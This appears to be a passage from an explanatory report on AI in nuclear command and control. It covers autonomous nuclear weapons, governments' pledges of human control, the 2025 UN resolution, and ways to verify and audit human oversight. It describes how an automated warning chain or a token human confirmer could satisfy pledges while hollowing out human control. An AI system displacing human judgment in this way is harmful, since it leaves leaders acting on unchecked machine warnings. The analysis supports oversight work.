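A person can also order a launch and leave the weapon to navigate without human control. Ballistic missiles already fly without human contact, but Hruby and Miller don't count them as fully autonomous, because people choose their targets and courses beforehand. A fully autonomous nuclear weapon could change course, avoid obstacles and interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human involvement. Hruby and Miller knew of none in 2021. The American B-21 bomber was to have an option to fly without a crew, but only on non-nuclear missions.

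In 2018 Russia announced two nuclear weapons that might operate autonomously. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could reportedly stay in the air for days. Nobody outside Russia seems to know how autonomous either would be. Hruby and Miller judged that Poseidon was probably semi-autonomous. Its warhead is so large that it wouldn't need precise targeting, so its operators would probably choose where to detonate it before launch, though it might steer around obstacles on the way. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing.

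Hruby and Miller see some possible benefits in autonomy. A weapon that could evade defenses would make its owner more confident of being able to retaliate, and one that found its target precisely might need a smaller warhead. But they recommend considering a ban on fully autonomous systems until engineers understand the technology and have proven it. Software still had trouble identifying objects reliably, responding in real time, navigating without GPS and resisting cyberattacks. False GPS signals can already send a drone off course. Militaries were also developing autonomous weapons before they had agreed on how to test them. An enemy that couldn't predict where such a weapon was going might assume the worst and escalate.

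Software has improved a lot since 2021, so the claim about identifying objects is the most likely to be out of date. But better navigation wouldn't make the weapon's movements easier for an enemy to interpret, or let a government that changed its mind recall it. If two countries agreed to a ceasefire on Tuesday, a nuclear-armed vehicle that was out of contact could still arrive on Thursday. Hruby and Miller discuss a proposal by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. That proposal addresses the ceasefire problem more directly, but Hruby and Miller prefer the broader ban for now, partly because they think it would be easier to verify.

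Even the broader ban might be hard to check, since a vehicle following a fixed route could look just like one choosing its own. The ban also might not cover Poseidon, which isn't fully autonomous if Russian officers choose its route and target before launch, although it could still be on its way after the war had ended.

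## What promises of human control cover

The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, five of the nine nuclear-armed states, have publicly promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of the process they cover and how easily a government could withdraw them.

### The wording and its legal force

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a Department of Defense policy document, contains the most detailed promise. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the most important word because it extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that reach the president. The Biden administration repeated the promise in an October 2024 policy on AI in national security,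 according to the Arms Control Association.

The Trump administration has retained most of the earlier commitment to human control. In its 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026). This version omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The change may be only stylistic, but it makes it easier to argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

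The American promise with the most legal force is Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025. Only Congress can repeal it, whereas a new administration can replace a posture review on its own. Under this section, it is national policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The clause is narrower than the promise in the posture review because it doesn't mention informing the president. It requires someone to take a deliberate step before a missile is launched, but doesn't require anyone to check a warning before the president sees it. A policy statement in a law usually carries no penalty, so its main use may be to help legislators challenge officials who depart from it.

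Britain's 2022 defense AI strategy promised that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used. In July of that year, Britain, France and the United States went further in a joint paper for an earlier NPT conference, promising "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. That paper is a statement of policy too, and no court could enforce it.

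The State Department's 2023 draft of an international declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, points out that the published version does not, so endorsing it did not commit countries to anything on nuclear weapons. The declaration relies on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", which each state can interpret for itself, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

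China's promise dates from the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the Chinese one refers to "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", while the American one leaves out "instead of AI". Neither account is a treaty, and both cover only that decision.

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. It called this approach an "immutable constant". The wording could apply to almost any nuclear task but doesn't commit Russia to keeping a person in any particular one. It would allow Perimeter, for instance, as long as the officers in the bunker made the final choice.

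Lin and Kimball quote no pledges from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. A pledge would be awkward for Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, as The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons* explains. The four states' votes at the United Nations are the main public evidence of where they stand.

### The UN vote and the diplomacy of 2026

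Mexico led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States would report on these policies voluntarily and could withhold information for national security reasons. The resolution is not legally binding.

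On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

The three Western nuclear powers had promised human control but opposed a resolution demanding it. Their votes don't necessarily mean they have changed their minds. The resolution covers whole command systems instead of particular actions. It also describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and these governments may have disliked that statement more than the part about AI. The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar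 one in 2024. Its delegation said the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the American vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that view.

Some of the resolution's supporters had reservations too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the disarmament committee's debate, the Swiss delegate said the text neglected what is distinctive about human control in the nuclear field and was vague about the next steps. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to seek agreement, and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities.

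The NPT conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. In June, governments met in Geneva to discuss military AI and international security, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first UN gathering on the subject. In September, Kimball (2026), who calls the Geneva talks inconclusive, urged Presidents Trump and Xi in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems at their Washington summit. Axios reported afterward that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but it isn't clear whether nuclear command is on the agenda. At a UN conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.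 All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### A president with nothing but the machine's advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* tests these promises on an imaginary command chain in which the national leader is the only person. One program might find forty rising missiles in the satellite data, a second might match them to radar tracks, and a third might report an attack to the president and recommend a response. The president can refuse, but he has no other information on which to base that decision. In his slides, Lin asks what "in the loop" would mean if GPT controlled every screen the president saw.

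Lin writes that such a chain technically satisfies a requirement for a human in the loop or in political control. It clearly satisfies the British strategy and the Biden-Xi statement, because a political leader still makes the decision. Section 1638 wouldn't prevent it either, because the automation ends with a recommendation and people would still have to carry out the order.

Lin seems less clearly right about the American formula of 2022. Detecting an attack is surely critical to informing the president, and no human takes part in detection in this chain. If every critical action needs a human in the loop, the government has broken its promise. But if the "loop" is the whole process from sensor to launch, the president is the human in it and the promise is kept. Lin says it is unclear whether the loop includes the assessment of early warning.

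The stricter reading fits the words "all actions" better. It also fits past practice. According to the Arms Control Association, people checked and analyzed what the command systems reported and dealt with technical faults, as well as deciding whether to launch. The chain is even harder to reconcile with the joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, which promises human control as well as involvement.

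Even on the strict reading, a government could comply with very little effort by seating an officer at the last screen before the president's and giving him ten seconds to press "confirm". A human would then take part in informing the president. But the officer would know only what the system showed him, so his confirmation would add no information to the warning, yet the president might trust the warning more because a person had approved it.

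This matters for current programs too. In March 2026, Admiral Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and helped analyze and interpret large streams of data. The passage Kimball quotes doesn't specify whether those data include missile warnings. If some of the data reach the president, the American promise requires a human somewhere in the process, but its wording leaves unclear how much that person should check.

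### "In the loop", "meaningful" and "appropriate"

"Human in the loop" means that a person has to take part before a process is complete. It doesn't specify what the person should know or be able to do. Lin therefore prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". He traces the first phrase to a 2016 briefing paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons and the second to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on those weapons.

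The officer with ten seconds is in the loop, but it's hard to call his control meaningful when he has no independent information and almost no time. Whether he exercises an "appropriate" level of judgment depends on who decides what is appropriate. An official could argue that ten seconds is all the situation allows when missiles are fifteen minutes away. That flexibility is useful in a rule that also covers weapons like a ship's automatic guns. In nuclear command, it would let officials require less judgment when time was short, which is also when a false alarm is most dangerous. "Meaningful" therefore seems the better word for nuclear weapons, because it suggests a minimum that applies even when time is short.

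Neither phrase has an agreed definition. Lin accepts this but thinks using them at least makes people ask what the human is supposed to do. A government could answer that question one job at a time. In a warning center, for example, it could require an officer to see the satellite and radar reports separately, have enough time to compare them, and have the authority to tell the president directly if the reports conflict. Lin's automated chain would meet none of these conditions. Engineers could design equipment to meet them, though they are too detailed to fit easily into a summit statement.

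No definition of human control would guarantee a good decision. Kimball points out that the world is already vulnerable to irrational behavior by the few people who can order the use of nuclear weapons. A president with an hour to decide, excellent information and complete control could still order a disastrous strike.

### What the promises leave open

The table sorts the promises by the five functions of nuclear command, which requires some interpretation. "Yes" means that a promise's wording appears to require some human role in that function. The last column applies the stricter reading of the promises on "informing".

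| Promise | Force management | Planning | Situation monitoring | Decision-making | Force direction | Does Lin's chain break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | No | Unclear | Yes, if it informs the president | Yes, for nuclear use | Yes | Probably |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | No | Unclear | Yes, if it informs leaders | Yes, for nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638, on human action | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes | No |
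| British AI strategy, 2022 | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, for nuclear use | No | No |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Only the UN resolution appears to cover every function, because it applies to command systems whatever their purpose. It is also the only text in the table that no nuclear-armed state supported.

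Leaving out force management does little harm when software orders spare parts, but force management also includes the screening of missile crews and the locks on weapons stores. The gap in planning is more worrying. If software picks a target in January, planners approve it after a quick look, and a president chooses the option that contains it in June, it is unclear whether the software's choice was "critical to informing" the president's decision. Lin lists recommendations on targeting among the tasks that the promises may not cover. Kimball wants an explicit rule against AI-assisted software selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones during a nuclear conflict.

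The decision-making function also includes decisions to move nuclear weapons, but several of the promises cover only their use. During a crisis, a government could let software order nuclear bombers to disperse to other airfields without breaking the Biden-Xi statement. An opponent might take the dispersal for preparation to attack. The statement also doesn't mention decisions to end an attack, unlike the American formula.

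Other dangers lie outside the five functions. For example, Lin notes that no government has made a political commitment to keep a human in the loop for attacks on satellites.

### Checking whether states keep their word

A rival government might doubt that the officer in the warning center exists, or that he has any real authority. Lin's doubts about verifying limits on submarine trackers apply to military AI in general, and he thinks even very intrusive inspections wouldn't help much. An honest state that signed an agreement would give up capabilities that might be useful, without being able to confirm that others were complying. He concludes that states shouldn't rely on such agreements.

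Even an inspector who could examine a warning program built with machine learning might be unable to predict what it would do, and technicians could replace the program as soon as the inspector left.

But Lin makes this argument mainly about AI that could help one state destroy another's nuclear forces. A state that secretly kept a submarine tracker, for example, would gain an advantage over rivals that had given theirs up. Secretly removing the people from its warning system, however, would expose a state to its own false alarms, so it has a reason to keep a promise to keep them there even if nobody checks. This reason would be much weaker for a government that valued speed above everything else, as supporters of an American dead hand come close to doing.

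Lin thinks governments could still share their concerns, explain what they mean by terms such as AI, and promise in principle to keep humans in charge. They could also give leaders more time to decide, which might reduce the pressure to automate. He suggests banning anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that arrive sooner by flying lower than usual. Other countries would be more likely to detect tests of these weapons than changes to a computer program, though a state could still build some in secret.

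The Arms Control Association proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. Kimball wants the separation to be physical. This would prevent a faulty warning program from launching missiles directly, and if a government ever allowed inspections, an inspector could check for a cable more easily than interpret a neural network. But it would not prevent the failure in Lin's automated chain, in which the president orders a launch because of a false warning.

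Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A report saying only that humans remain in control would be almost worthless. A report that two officers on every shift compare radar and satellite data without AI would be much more useful, because a leaked contract or a former officer could reveal if it was false. Such detail would also let governments discover that they mean different things by "human control". States would be reluctant to publish this because it could help an enemy plan an attack.

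Audits could go further without publishing anything. A country's own inspectors, with security clearances, could examine the software, watch the crews at work and interview them in private. A rival would have to take their findings on trust, so this wouldn't solve the problem Lin describes. But many of the dangers come from a state's own AI failing, and the people who most need to know about those failures work for the same government as the inspectors. Before program managers buy a new warning display, an audit could show them whether the officer using it would still have anything to check.
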